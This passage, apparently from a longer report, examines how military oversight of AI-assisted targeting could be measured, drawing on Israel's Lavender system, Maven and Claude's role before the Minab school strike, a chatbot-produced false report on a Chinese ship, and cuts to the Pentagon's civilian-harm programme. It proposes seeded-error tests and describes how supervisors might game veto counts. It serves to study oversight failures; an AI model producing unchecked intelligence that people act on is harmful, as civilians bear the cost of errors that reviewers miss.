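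The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because people under pressure can skip an independent examination that the procedure requires. As described earlier, Kahn and colleagues doubt that the seconds-long checks were the main problem. The army has not published the logs that could show how long reviewers spent or what they opened.

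Review times would have been a useful warning sign, but a catch rate would have been better. According to +972's sources, the 10% figure came from a manual check of several hundred of Lavender's selections, so someone had measured the system's accuracy. The sources also said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a name with a militant. Most of them would have passed a check that the target was male, so reviewers who checked nothing else would have caught almost none of the errors.

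An examiner could have planted profiles of men known to be civil defence workers and counted how many the reviewers rejected. No public account describes such a test. Even if the army's description of its procedure is accurate, the result would have shown whether the independent examinations worked.

### Maven, Claude and the school in Minab

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. They put the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. On the first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123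 children.

The site had changed long before the strike. Satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the neighbouring military compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The explanation of how the school remained a target comes mostly from anonymous officials involved in a Pentagon investigation. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late September, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike.

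An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff later reviewed the building again without updating that database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. With Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in past conflicts.

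Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign also blamed humans. Their view is compatible with the later account of overreliance, because software can work as designed while its users expect it to do more than it was designed to do. The database was out of date before any software ranked the site, and the public evidence doesn't show whether Claude affected the school's place on the list.

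A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in another strike that day. The mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

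The age of the latest independent check on each target's use is a more useful measure than the 86 seconds per target that commentators calculated, which would probably not have exposed this failure. Better scores for recognising vehicles or vetoing doubtful attacks probably would not have exposed it either. If planners had sorted the list by the date of the latest check, a site that had kept its classification through years of visible changes might have stood out. One House bill would require a second source, but that would have helped only if the source was newer than the changes.

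Central Command could also have asked its staff whether Maven would warn them about a target with outdated intelligence, then tested Maven on a few known cases. This forecasting exercise, described earlier for commanders, would have revealed the mistaken expectation in an afternoon. None of the published accounts mentions anyone running it or tracking how old the checks were.

The number of people who reviewed the site would have made the review seem more reliable than it was. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a mistake, they would all miss it only about 3% of the time. If all five relied on the same database entry, they could all miss it close to 50% of the time.

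A separate civilian-harm team might have provided a somewhat independent check. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. The officials said that no one on the team reviewed the school. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had also decided not to involve it. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

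Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the tools had already caught some anomalies, but that doesn't show how many they missed. To find out, examiners would need to plant outdated entries and see how many the tools catch. Examiners should also check whether staff now review the intelligence less carefully because they expect the tools to do it.

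### The report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an American intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the false claim for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that their account relies on four anonymous sources and that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

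Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the operation. CNN could not determine what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

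The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because decision-makers are used to trusting reports in that format and nothing in the polished layout showed that a chatbot had supplied the main claim. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, but acknowledges that CNN's account does not explain exactly how the analyst reached the conclusion. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad officers had always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI made it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

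The officials who stopped the operation caught a real error, but their catch rate can't be calculated from this one case because nobody has said how many false reports went unnoticed. The force could estimate the error rate by giving a random sample of AI-assisted reports to analysts who see only the original sources. It should also record when staff catch each error. If most corrections come after aircraft have taken off, the earlier checks are not working.

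To draw that sample, the force would have to know which reports used AI. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials told CNN no single standard existed for checking AI-produced information. One source familiar with military policy saw "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone was collecting these measures across the force.

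### The programme that investigated civilian harm

Measuring missed errors depends on someone finding out whom an attack harmed. In 2022 the US Department of Defense (DoD) adopted a plan for preventing, investigating and responding to civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. By the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025, the department had not fully implemented any of the objectives.

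Some of the delay came before the current administration's changes. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign lead offices for the actions until December 2024. Then, in February 2025, senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. The Secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped funding a civilian harm data platform that had been on track to enter use on 1 October 2025. The steering committee had stopped meeting, and many specialists had left or moved to other jobs.

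The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department may not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief partly agreed with the recommendations but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance, so the inspector general left the recommendations unresolved. At a House hearing, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the Pentagon remained committed to reducing harm and suggested that reorganisation explained some of the disruption, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the programme seemed to be "gutted".

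The Intercept (2026) reports that the commander overseeing the Iran war said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, a task the unfunded database could have helped with. Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون*, citing The Intercept, says that Southern Command, which runs operations in Latin America, no longer had a way to receive reports of civilian casualties.

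Weaker investigation can also make supervisors look better. Suppose the force confirms all 14 of the supervisor's correct vetoes in the invented missions but discovers only two of the six wrong attacks that went ahead. The catch rate would appear to be 14 out of 16, or 88%, instead of 70%. If the force stopped looking for wrong attacks, the rate would appear to be 100%.

Official totals can also exclude some deaths. The Pentagon's count of civilians killed in 2025 leaves out everyone killed in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Even with a complete count, investigators would still have to connect each death to a decision log to evaluate oversight.

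*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the reaction to civilian deaths could lead to a partial restoration of the civilian-protection programme. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). An assistant may sort reports faster, but someone still has to establish what happened on the ground, and assessors should check its conclusions as they would any other machine's.

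### How people learn to satisfy the measures

Oversight can weaken without anyone trying to cheat. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) finds that operators review an agent's outputs less critically as it proves useful. This finding is based partly on 14 expert interviews about AI in general. The paper recommends monitoring how people respond to the agent as well as what the agent does.

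If a unit normally catches 70% of errors, a force could plant ten errors a month and investigate whenever the unit catches three or fewer. A unit still performing at its normal rate would do that badly in only about 1% of months. But if the rate fell to 50%, it would take about six months on average to trigger an investigation. Pooling results from similar units would reveal a general decline sooner.

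Once careers depend on a measure, people also have a reason to manipulate it. Forces could reduce the temptation by using live checks mainly to improve displays, procedures and courses, and leaving decisions about individuals to certification tests. Some temptation would remain, because forces would still have to act if live checks showed that a supervisor repeatedly missed obvious errors.

If commanders treat vetoes as proof of care, supervisors may add a few just to look careful. In the invented missions, 14 of the 23 vetoes, or 61%, stopped a wrong attack. Adding ten random vetoes would reduce that share to about 43%. Assessors could detect the drop by checking how many vetoes in a random sample stopped a wrong attack. But a supervisor judged only on that share would veto only the most obvious mistakes, so assessors also need to measure the catch rate on seeded errors.

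To find out whether supervisors are just waiting for a minimum review time to pass, assessors can plant errors that are visible only on a second screen, such as a hospital marked on the map, and check whether supervisors catch more of them in longer reviews. If the system cancels attacks that nobody reviews, a supervisor who fears blame may let an attack expire instead of vetoing it. The log should record each expired attack as a decision, and assessors should score it like a veto.

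Unreported errors are harder to find, because the unit that made a mistake often controls the evidence. Confidential reporting, which civil aviation already uses, could partly remedy this. American pilots can report mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. A military version could offer similar protection for honest mistakes, but not for crimes or deliberate concealment.

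Evaluators can estimate how many errors are missing from one list by comparing it with a second. Suppose a unit reports 12 wrong attacks, outside investigators find 15, and six appear on both lists. The investigators found half of the errors the unit reported. If they also found half of all the errors, the total is about 30, and the unit reported 40% of them. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent. But an attack that killed many people is more likely to appear on both, so the true total is probably higher than 30.
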